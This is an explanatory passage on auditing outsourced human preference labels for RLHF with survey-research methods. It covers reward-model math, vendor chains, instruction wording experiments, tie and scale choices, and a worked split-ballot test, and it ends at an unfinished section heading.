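# Auditing Outsourced Human Preference Data with the Methods of Survey Research

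## How preference labels are bought, and why survey research applies

A preference label records which of two AI model answers a person judged better, or the score a person gave an answer. Companies that build chatbots use these labels to train their models toward answers that people like. Most of these companies (the clients) pay an outside company (the vendor), which pays people (contractors) to read pairs of answers and choose between them.

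Survey research is organized in a similar way. A client pays a polling firm, the firm pays interviewers, and the interviewers collect answers out of the client's sight. Statisticians have been classifying the resulting errors since the 1940s. An auditor of preference labels can use much of their work, but not all of it, because a contractor's job differs from an interviewer's in one important way.

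### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Developers use preference labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow requests. Second, the developer collects preference labels and trains a reward model to predict them. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No contractor takes part in the third step, so a fault in the labels can affect answers that no person ever reads.

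To make a label, a contractor reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and two answers to it. In an example from Eckman (2025), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a user asks about the weather. One answer is "It is 28°C and humid", and the other gives the same facts more chattily and adds that it feels sticky. Neither is wrong, but the contractor has to pick one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, though developers often reduce the response to a win or loss before training. The label records only how the two answers compare, so the preferred answer may still be bad.

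The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score r. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the plain weather answer scores 1.2 and the chatty one 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a contractor will choose the plain answer about 73 times in 100. It would predict 50 times if the scores were equal, and about 88 if the plain answer scored 2 points higher. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2.

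Training works in the other direction, from observed choices to scores. Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one. If the plain answer scores 1 point higher than the chatty one, a label favouring the plain answer adds 0.31 and a label favouring the chatty one adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If many contractors judged this pair, the total would be lowest when the predicted share choosing the plain answer matched the actual share.

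So a difference of 1 means that about 73% of these contractors, working under these instructions, would pick the plain answer, not that the answer is better by one unit. The formula has no term for who chose or how carefully, so 27 people who chose the chatty weather report because they liked it have the same effect on the scores as 27 who chose it without reading.

### Preference labels in 2026

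RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or code runs. Much of the rest now relies on AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of a person or grades an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Cost is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

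AI companies have also begun paying professionals to write out, at length, what counts as good work in their field. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes this as a response to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable.

Developers still use preference labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training texts, although that line doesn't specify how much of the data came from people. Human review also continues on a large scale. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported on agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors, and on people who lost their jobs reviewing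 ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI because they had used AI tools to do the work. This is a form of fabrication if the agreement was for human judgment.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". He expects large training efforts to keep including some human feedback for this reason. But human labels have low bias only if nothing in the instructions, pay or recruitment pushes the contractors in the same direction, and clients that buy labels from a vendor usually have not checked for this.

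### Client, vendor, contractor, reviewer

Outsiders know little about which companies supply data work to which tech firms. Silva used public sources to map these relationships in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work, and Amazon apparently used 18 of them. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others are crowdwork platforms, such as Scale AI and Mercor, where a large pool of online workers takes on tasks or projects. The map is probably incomplete, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the labelling services they used.

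The client, which knows what the labels are for, agrees the instructions with the vendor and then receives finished labels, typically in weekly batches. It does not see how the vendor recruited the workers or what the vendor told them beyond the agreed text, and it does not routinely hear their complaints. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which documents a public set of preference labels, shows how much of the contact with workers a vendor can handle. Scale AI contracted the workers and listed their pay on its own platform, and the Remotasks support team reviewed their concerns. In such a project, a contractor who finds an instruction baffling tells the vendor, and the client learns of it only if the vendor passes it on.

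The vendor can see far more of the work. It knows who the contractors are and can watch them. Mercor, for example, required one woman, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, to install monitoring software on her computer. But the vendor does not normally see what happens to the reward model afterwards, and it has a commercial interest in how its own labels are judged.

Contractors often see little besides the instructions and the task. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her work went on to reviewers, and the project stopped two days after she began. Silva adds that crowdwork platforms pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result. A person in that position has some reason to guess which answer the client would like rather than judge which is better.

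The reviewer usually works for the vendor and sees the finished label without having watched the contractor make it. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, about 200 contractors in the United States scored answers for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Scale AI then put every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. This kind of review catches labels that break the instructions. But if reviewers changed or removed unusual labels before delivery, high agreement in the delivered file reflects both the contractors' judgment and the reviewers' reading of the instructions, and an auditor cannot tell from the file alone how much each contributed.

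### An invented delivery

A fictional order with round numbers makes these problems easier to work through. A client buys 40,000 comparisons, half from Vendor X and half from Vendor Y. Each vendor assigns 100 contractors, and each contractor labels 200 comparisons, so the order involves 200 people and each comparison gets one label. At the prices Lambert gives, the order costs between $40,000 and $400,000, or more if the prompts are hard. AI feedback on the same comparisons would cost less than $400.

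Real orders can involve many more people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used over 6,400 contractors from 77 countries and regions, with three to five on each comparison. It also had two vendors, but Scale AI handled general questions, science and code, while a company called Translated handled the multilingual part. If the two vendors' labels differed, nobody could tell whether the vendors or the languages were the cause. The fictional client avoids this problem by sending Vendor X and Vendor Y the same mix of prompts.

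### The case for treating labels as survey data

The idea of studying the people behind the labels is older than the current industry, but the fullest case for using survey methods to do so came in a position paper at a machine learning conference in July 2024. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) pointed out that a labelling task is much like a web survey, because in both a person reads something on a screen and picks one of a few fixed responses. They argued that in both cases each response should capture the person's actual judgment, and the people who respond should represent those whose judgment matters.

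The paper uses a standard account of how people answer survey questions to explain why responses go wrong. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the available options. Each step takes effort, and people save effort where they can. They skip instructions they think they already understand, or take the first option that seems good enough. Survey researchers call this satisficing. A contractor on the 150th comparison of the week can do the same, for example by reading only the opening of each answer.

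Eckman and colleagues used this account to develop hypotheses about the wording of instructions, the order of items, the use of examples, and whether to offer a "don't know" option. They also proposed practices that are routine in surveys but less so in labelling, such as testing the instructions on a small group first and keeping paradata, the records of how long people spent on each screen and what they did there. They asked developers to publish their instructions and describe their contractors, because other researchers need this information to test the hypotheses.

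Who takes the work can also bias the labels. Suppose a cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes signs up to label photographs of possible parking violations. The resentment makes the cyclist more likely both to accept the job and to see a violation. Selection bias arises when the same trait affects who takes a job and how they label. The paper suggests that RLHF may be especially exposed to this bias because its questions are matters of opinion. Of the contractors who produced data for OpenAI's early model InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi. A client could recruit more widely, give some labels more weight than others, or train contractors to judge alike. Such training removes real differences of opinion along with the mistakes.

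The survey findings rest on decades of experiments, but the evidence on labels was much thinner in 2024. The main experiments the paper could cite had people mark tweets as hateful or offensive, which is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers. The paper reports no known labelling research on wording or reading level. It is therefore best read as a well-founded list of things to test.

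### Errors of measurement and of representation

Survey researchers organise these problems with the total survey error framework, which makes two distinctions. The textbook chapter *The total survey error framework*, from *Bit by Bit*, explains both simply. The first is between bias, which is systematic error, and variance, which is random error. If someone repeated the same survey 1,000 times, the bias would be the difference between the average result and the truth, and the variance would be the spread of the results around their average.

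If the fictional client bought its 40,000 comparisons 1,000 times and calculated each time how often the longer answer won, the results would vary. If every label were independent and the true figure were near half, they would typically vary by about a quarter of a percentage point, since √(0.25/40,000) = 0.0025. In reality, one person's 200 labels resemble each other, so the results vary more, and the design effect measures by how much. Hiring more contractors would reduce this variation but not bias. If a line in the instructions leads all 200 contractors to reward length, an order ten times the size will produce a more precise result with the same bias.

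The framework's other distinction concerns where an error enters. Errors of measurement arise between what a person thinks and what ends up in the data. Errors of representation arise because the wrong people, or too few of them, supplied the data. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, list the usual components, any of which can add bias or variance. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, carried the main ones over to labelling in a course for survey researchers, with contractor effects in the place of interviewer effects. Filled out for preference labels, the list looks like this:

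| Component | In a survey | In an order of preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (measurement) | The question misses the concept | "Which is better?" picks up polish when the client wanted accuracy |
| Measurement error (measurement) | Wording, interviewer or respondent distorts the answer | Instructions, the order of the answers, or the contractor's habits and haste distort the choice |
| Processing (measurement) | An office worker miscodes an answer | A reviewer overwrites a sound choice, or software swaps the two answers |
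| Coverage (representation) | The address list omits some households | The vendor has no contractors from some groups of users |
| Sampling (representation) | By chance, the sample is unusual | By chance, these 200 contractors are unusual |
| Non-response (representation) | People refuse or are out | Contractors decline the project, skip items or quit |
| Adjustment (representation) | Weights correct the sample badly | The client filters or weights the labels badly |

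Some rows of the table fit preference labeling better than others. Coverage assumes a known population, and nobody has settled what that is for a chatbot. It might be the people who use the model or everyone its answers affect, and Eckman and colleagues deliberately left that question for later. A label order also involves a sample of prompts, which most surveys lack. Even if the contractors are perfectly chosen, a reward model trained on their judgments of unusual prompts will do badly on ordinary ones.

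Processing errors usually get too little attention. *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a review of telephone surveys, found research on errors from questions, questionnaire length, respondents and interviewers, but no article on processing error. When a client orders preference labels, much of the processing happens during the vendor's review, where the client is even less likely to notice errors.

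### Interviewer and respondent in one person

In an interview survey, the interviewer's job is to ask questions and record the respondent's answers faithfully. If a supervisor doubts the record, someone can call the respondent and ask again. In preference labeling, a single contractor reads the question, forms the judgment and records it, so the only person to call back is the contractor whose work is in doubt.

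An audit has to treat the contractor as both a respondent and an interviewer. Contractors work alone, as web survey respondents do, but a web respondent mostly answers questions about their own life, once each. A contractor in the fictional delivery judges 200 pairs of texts by the same method, so any quirk of that method is repeated across all 200 labels, just as an interviewer's manner can affect all of that interviewer's interviews.

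Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference into symbols. The usual survey model is

Y_it = μ_i + ε_it

Here μ_i is the true value for person i, and ε_it is the error on occasion t. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In labelling, the true value moves from the person to the item:

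Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

In the basic model, item j has a correct label, which contractor i may or may not give. Errors come from the difficulty of the item, the contractor's standing habits, and passing lapses such as tiredness. This is too simple for matters of opinion, so the model is extended to give each contractor a personal truth about each item, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij. The term δ_ij is sincere disagreement and should not count as error. Yet a contractor who likes chatty answers and one who misread the instructions as asking for them can deliver identical files.

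The choice between these models changes the results of an audit. Chew and colleagues found that the same dataset pointed to difficult items under one definition of error and to inconsistent people under another. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and gave written reasons. Two months later they assessed the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had given them. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, the error rate varied mainly between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between people. When a label counted as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between people. Four people are too few for either estimate of the variation between people to be very reliable, and logical inference has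 clearer right answers than preference does.

Developers who build reward models face this ambiguity every time contractors disagree. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the developers averaged the three closest scores on each comparison. If even those three lay more than two points apart, they excluded the comparison from reward model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that contractors had missed something important. Discarding the comparison is reasonable if someone overlooked a mistake in one of the answers, but if people want different things, it removes the comparisons most useful for teaching the reward model that they do. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that some contractors hold no preference and answer only because the form requires it (a non-attitude, in survey terms).

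The fictional client cannot see whether contractors disagree, because each comparison has only one label. Suppose one contractor at Vendor X chose the chattier answer 150 times out of 200, while most colleagues did so about 100 times. This may reflect a sincere taste that many users share, a misreading of the instructions, or a habit of clicking on whichever answer looks longer. To find out, the client would need the same contractor to judge some pairs again, other contractors to judge those pairs too, and a record of how long each judgment took. A standard file of prompts, answers and choices contains none of this, and timing records cannot be recreated once the work is over.

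## Writing and testing the instructions

The client has to decide what it wants contractors to judge before it writes the instructions, and an auditor has to find out what the client decided before counting errors. For example, a contractor might choose the chattier answer 150 times out of 200. Those labels may all be sound if the instructions asked for personal taste, but many are wrong if the instructions said to prefer the plainer of two equally accurate answers.

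### Own view or a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. "Descriptive" instructions ask contractors for their own view, so the labels work like a survey of what people believe. "Prescriptive" instructions set out one belief in a guide, and contractors apply it whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. If the instructions don't make clear which approach to take, the labels will mix the contractors' beliefs with the client's in unknown proportions.

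Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by having 60 contractors mark 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly divided the contractors into three groups of 20, and everyone marked every post. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using a detailed guide. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guide, and 0.15 with the short definition.

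The third group's result is the worrying one, because its question sounded like a rule but its members disagreed as much as people reporting their feelings. "Choose the more helpful answer", followed by a sentence defining "helpful", is much like what that group received. The experiment was small and concerned hate speech, so the 0.15 figure can't be used to predict results for preference labels, but a client shouldn't assume that a short rule produces rule-based labels.

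When annotators must apply a rule, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guide or that the guide has a gap, and the client can fix either. When they give their own views instead, disagreement may come from carelessness or a real difference of opinion, and kappa cannot distinguish the two. A vendor that guarantees 85% agreement on own-view labels can probably meet that guarantee only by hiring like-minded people or training them to think alike.

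The choice also affects what the reward model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 contractors would rather read the plain weather answer than the chatty one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the plain answer a lead of about 0.4 points. If the guide says to prefer facts without padding, perhaps 95 would choose the plain answer, and its lead grows to about 2.9. The increase comes only from the clarity of the rule, since the contractors like the plain answer no more than before.

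With own-view labels, the model learns the average taste of whoever the vendor hired, so recruitment matters a great deal. Röttger and colleagues point out that capturing the spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens or hundreds of people. One study they cite collected judgments from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. The invented order has one label per comparison, so it can show only average tastes. Who the contractors are matters less with rule-based labels, because the model learns the values of whoever wrote the guide, though contractors still use their own judgment on cases the guide doesn't cover.

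### What published guides asked for

Two guides from 2022 took very different approaches. Anthropic's relied on contractors' own views, mostly leaving them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how contractors chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

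Anthropic told its contractors that "lying isn't helpful", but it didn't expect much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Their choices therefore measured whether an answer seemed honest. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the contractors only about 63% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%. That figure would be alarming if the contractors had been applying a strict rule, but they were asked for their own views, so it might just mean that they and the researchers like different things. The sample is a bigger problem, because at one stage roughly 20 contractors had supplied about 80% of the data, which is a very small group for a survey of what people find helpful.

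OpenAI wrote something closer to a rulebook for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces part of the guide for the final evaluation, which defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gives examples of each, and explains what to do when they conflict. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually take priority. Helpfulness takes priority if one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject isn't high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. Contractors were to decide borderline cases by their own preference, asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

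When collecting training labels, however, OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first. Contractors who followed their instructions could therefore prefer a very useful answer with a small factual error in training, but reject it in the same comparison during evaluation. An auditor who checked the training labels against the evaluation guide would wrongly count some of them as errors. OpenAI also revised the wording of the instructions during the project. Every label should therefore include the version number of the guide in force when the contractor made it.

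Much of what outsiders know about commercial guides in 2026 comes from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. In one guide, an excellent answer is accurate and helpful, with a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also have to steer the model away from sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and from talking about itself as if it were human. At Microsoft, contractors choose between two edits of a user's picture. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarises another report based on leaked documents, lists their criteria: whether the edit follows the request, whether it leaves the rest of the picture alone, whether it has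 visible flaws, and its overall quality.

These guides mix rules with instructions that call for personal judgment. The instruction against sycophancy is clearly a rule, since it changes a label only if the contractor would otherwise have chosen the flattering answer. "Appropriately warm" requires more judgment, because two contractors can disagree about where warmth turns into flattery while both follow the guide. The leaks cover particular projects, so they don't establish how common this mix is.

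### Experiments on wording and layout

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question alter the answers. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" it. Questions of opinion are more sensitive to such changes than questions of fact. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) started from the cigarette advertising example and ran a labelling experiment.

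In one study, 917 contractors in the United States labelled 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Each contractor was randomly assigned one of five layouts and labelled up to 50 tweets. Every tweet got three labels in each layout.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
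| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hateful, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive, then all again for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People given a list of boxes tend to tick only one or two, whereas separate questions make them consider each item. In layouts D and E, each question got fewer positive answers when it came second than when it came first, which is consistent with annotators getting tired.

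The smallest gaps in the table deserve some caution. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hateful labels between B and C, and say their tests account for the grouping of labels by contractor. But the published percentages give a t of about 2.1 if every label is treated as independent, and accounting for grouping usually lowers t. Comparing the same tweets across layouts may have raised it. Even so, a difference this small is a weak basis for preferring one layout.

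The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on the labels from each layout. On test labels from all five layouts combined, the model trained on layout A detected offensive tweets with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. A's model also did worst on A's own test labels, so it did not score lower only because most of the combined test labels came from other layouts.

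The order of the items also affects the labels. Beck and colleagues (2024) found that contractors were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive when it came later in the session. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) that the study's design couldn't show why. Possible explanations include fatigue and contrast, in which a very hateful tweet makes the next one look mild. Similarly, a contractor quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. Shuffling the items separately for each contractor doesn't remove these effects, but it stops them from pushing everyone's label on the same item in the same direction.

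Examples in a guide can also steer contractors. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that contractors wrote after reading a few samples. On average, 73% of the samples in a guide followed one wording pattern, and so did about 60% of the contractors' questions. In one dataset about time, every sample question on duration used "how long", as did 88% of the contractors' questions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing samples, the patterns became much rarer, which suggests that people's usual phrasing doesn't fully explain them.

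The copying also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained some models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was narrower for larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.0.

None of these experiments asked people to compare two chatbot answers. Contractors who choose between answers can't copy an example the way Parmar and colleagues observed when people wrote questions. But if the longer answer wins in every example, contractors might reasonably conclude that the client wants longer answers. The client can guard against this cheaply by balancing the examples, or by showing different examples to different contractors, as Parmar and colleagues suggest.

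*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared two kinds of feedback on model answers, scores for single answers and rankings of answers against each other, collected from both people and AI. The two kinds often conflicted. The researchers then trained one reward model on each kind and used it to pick the best of several answers. Evaluators favoured the system built from the same kind of feedback they were giving. A client that tests its chatbot in the same format it used for training can therefore get a flattering result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more broadly that training often treats the effects of how a question was asked as if they were human values. But neither paper is a randomised test of two wordings of a preference instruction, so a client that wants to know the effect of its own wording will have to run one.

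### Ties, refusals and scales

A client has to decide whether contractors may call two answers equal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did not allow ties, so that contractors would look harder for small differences. The results give this choice some support, since contractors showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score. OpenAI encouraged ties for InstructGPT and then dropped them before training the reward model. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the contractor expressed more than the weakest available preference. An evaluation in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) offered "Response A", "Response B" and "Tie".

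These choices can change what the reward model learns even when opinions stay the same. Suppose 40 contractors prefer the plain weather answer, 20 prefer the chatty one, and 40 see no difference. If the client allows ties and discards them, the plain answer wins 40 of 60 comparisons and leads by 0.69 points. If the client forces a choice and the undecided split evenly, the plain answer wins 60 of 100 and leads by 0.41. If the undecided all choose the chatty answer because it is longer, it wins 60 of 100 and leads by 0.41. A client that allows ties and keeps them in the file can count them before deciding what to do with them.

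A contractor who can't read the programming language used in both answers has no opinion about which is better, which is different from judging them tied. In a 2022 experiment on hateful and offensive tweets, which Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of contractors used a "don't know" option, and the overall distribution of labels barely changed. This is some evidence against the objection that the option gives people an easy way out, though the figure might be higher for long technical answers, which are harder to compare. *HelpSteer2-Preference* let contractors skip a task or declare that neither answer was valid, and this left fewer than 10% of samples with under three usable labels. The client should keep these as separate options, since a skipped task may call for a different contractor and two bad answers call for a better model.

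Longer scales record how strong a preference is, but contractors have to use them in the same way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a six-step scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Filtering out outlying labels and heavily disputed pairs, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The filtering raised kappa without making the contractors more consistent, so an auditor should always ask for the kappa on the raw labels.

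Recording the strength of preferences helped only a little in training. A reward model that ignored strength scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a public test of whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. When the developers made a "much better" label count three times as much as a "slightly better" one, the score rose to 92.7%. Another method, which required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, left it at 91.5%. If a client plans to reduce every label to a win or a loss, a long scale mostly adds work, unless the client uses the weakest preferences to find pairs that are nearly tied.

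### Position, criteria and reading level

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, contractors preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, but the developers could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second answers. Placing answers in random order makes it easier to separate the effect of position from that of quality. In the randomly ordered data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. The human result is good evidence against a large overall position bias among those people, although some individuals could favour the first answer and others the second.

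A client can detect position habits by showing the same pair twice with the answers swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a test with 15 pairs and their reversed copies, counting how often a person's choice followed the position. A person who guesses will also pick the same side twice in about half the pairs. But a guesser's repeated choices are split about evenly between left and right, while those of someone with a position habit are mostly on one side. The test is possible only if the software records where each answer appeared.

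The instructions can ask for one overall choice, or for separate judgments of accuracy, clarity and so on. Separate judgments let the client change how much each quality counts later without buying new labels. Making them first may also change the overall choice. Contractors for *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored each answer on several qualities before choosing between the answers, and their choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. They may have cared most about helpfulness, or they may have wanted their choice to match the scores they had just given. Asking half the contractors for the overall choice first would help distinguish these explanations.

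Even a step that collects no judgment can affect later ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people did an added exercise meant to draw on their own experience before they rated harm, and 44 did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings on average, 3.12 against 2.78, and their labels varied more. These were harm ratings, not preferences, but Project Lily also has an added step, the summary of what the user wants. This step probably makes contractors read the prompt properly, but it could also tie them to a first guess about the user's intent.

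The guide has to be detailed enough to produce agreement but short enough that people will read it. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, contractors agreed only when they had detailed guidelines, but people often skip instructions, and survey respondents rarely click on links to definitions. Eckman and colleagues recommend writing at or below an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) and putting any necessary definitions in the question itself. InstructGPT's labelling screen put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups, where many people would probably never see it.

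A sensible compromise is to put the few rules that decide most cases on the labelling screen and leave the rest in a reference guide. To check whether contractors use the guide, the client can have them record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. A rule that nobody cites may be unnecessary, or contractors may not have read that far. Recording guidelines takes extra time, so a client might require it for only a sample of comparisons. It makes little sense when the instructions ask for contractors' own views, because there is no rule to cite.

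### Interviews and a pilot

Asking contractors whether the instructions are clear is a poor way to test the instructions, because people can be sure they understand an instruction and still interpret it differently from one another. All 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but OpenAI had picked its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers.

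Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to find such differences. The interviewer watches someone do the task, asks them to think aloud, and then asks what they took particular words to mean. For the invented order, the client might interview five contractors from each vendor, ideally using pairs in which its criteria conflict, such as a short, correct answer against a longer one with more detail and a small error. If a contractor says "I went for the one that looked more thorough", the client learns the reason for the choice, which the label doesn't record.

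The client should then revise the wording and repeat the interviews with different contractors. It should select them at random, since a vendor would have an incentive to send its best people. It should also conduct the interviews itself, since vendor staff might explain the instructions during them.

Interviews show what can go wrong, but the client needs a pilot, a small trial run under normal working conditions, to learn how often it does. Twenty contractors labelling 50 comparisons each would produce 1,000 labels, enough to see how often people skip, choose a tie, or finish too quickly to have read the answers. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a choice after 15 seconds suggests that the contractor skimmed. If many people do this, the task may be too long or the pay too low for the time it takes. If the wording changes after the pilot, the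 client should keep the pilot labels out of the final delivery.

### A split-ballot test on the invented order

A split-ballot test gives different wordings of an instruction to randomly assigned groups and compares the results. Suppose the interviews suggest that contractors treat length as a sign of quality. One group gets the original instruction, "Choose the better answer", and the other gets a version that adds "Length alone does not make an answer better". Before running the test, the client decides to measure how often contractors choose the longer answer, because if it looked at 20 measures afterwards, one would probably appear to differ by chance.

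The client draws 40 contractors at random from each vendor and gives half of each group the old wording and half the new. Each wording therefore goes to 40 people, 20 from each vendor. Each person labels 50 pairs of answers, and the two groups cover the same 2,000 pairs. In every pair, one answer is clearly longer than the other. Each contractor sees only one wording, because someone who had read the sentence about length would probably remember it. The contractors also shouldn't discuss the task, but this is hard to prevent. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that people working on OpenAI's projects ask each other for advice in Slack channels.

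Under the old wording, the longer answer wins 1,180 of 2,000 comparisons, or 59%. Under the new one it wins 1,100, or 55%. If all 4,000 labels were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.59 × 0.41/2,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/2,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The difference of 4 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce only about once in 100 tests if the wording had no effect. The client might well announce that the new sentence works.

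But the labels are not independent, since some people choose long answers far more often than others. The simplest remedy is to calculate one percentage for each contractor and treat the test as a comparison of 40 people with 40 people. Suppose the percentages have a standard deviation of 12 points within each group. The standard error is then

√(12²/40 + 12²/40) ≈ 2.7 points

The difference is now only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one test in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to +9 points, so the new sentence might have no effect or quite a large one. The variance is about 2.9 times what the first calculation assumed, a ratio called the design effect.

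A client that doesn't want to rely on the formula can shuffle the two wordings among the contractors within each vendor 10,000 times and recalculate the difference each time. The share of shuffles that produce a gap of 4 points or more in either direction estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Each contractor's labels have to stay together, because shuffling labels individually would repeat the mistake in the first calculation.

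To get a clearer answer, the client should add more people before asking each person for more labels. If all 200 contractors labeled 50 comparisons each, or 10,000 in total, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, and a difference of 4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Having the original 80 people label 200 comparisons each would take 16,000 labels, and the standard error would still be about 2.3 points.

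A clear difference would show that the sentence changed the labels, but not that it improved them, because some questions need long answers. Before the test, the client should therefore have its own staff mark which of the 2,000 pairs have a longer answer that is merely padded. If the new wording makes the longer answer lose mainly in those pairs, it is working as intended. If contractors also start rejecting long answers that needed the length, the new wording has replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias against them.

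## Setting pay and securing records in the vendor contract

Even when contractors fully understand the instructions, how much effort they put into each comparison depends partly on their pay, which the client often leaves to the vendor. The vendor contract is the client's main chance to influence pay. It also determines which records the client will receive, so the client has to work out what an audit needs before any labels arrive.

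### Two layers of hidden effort

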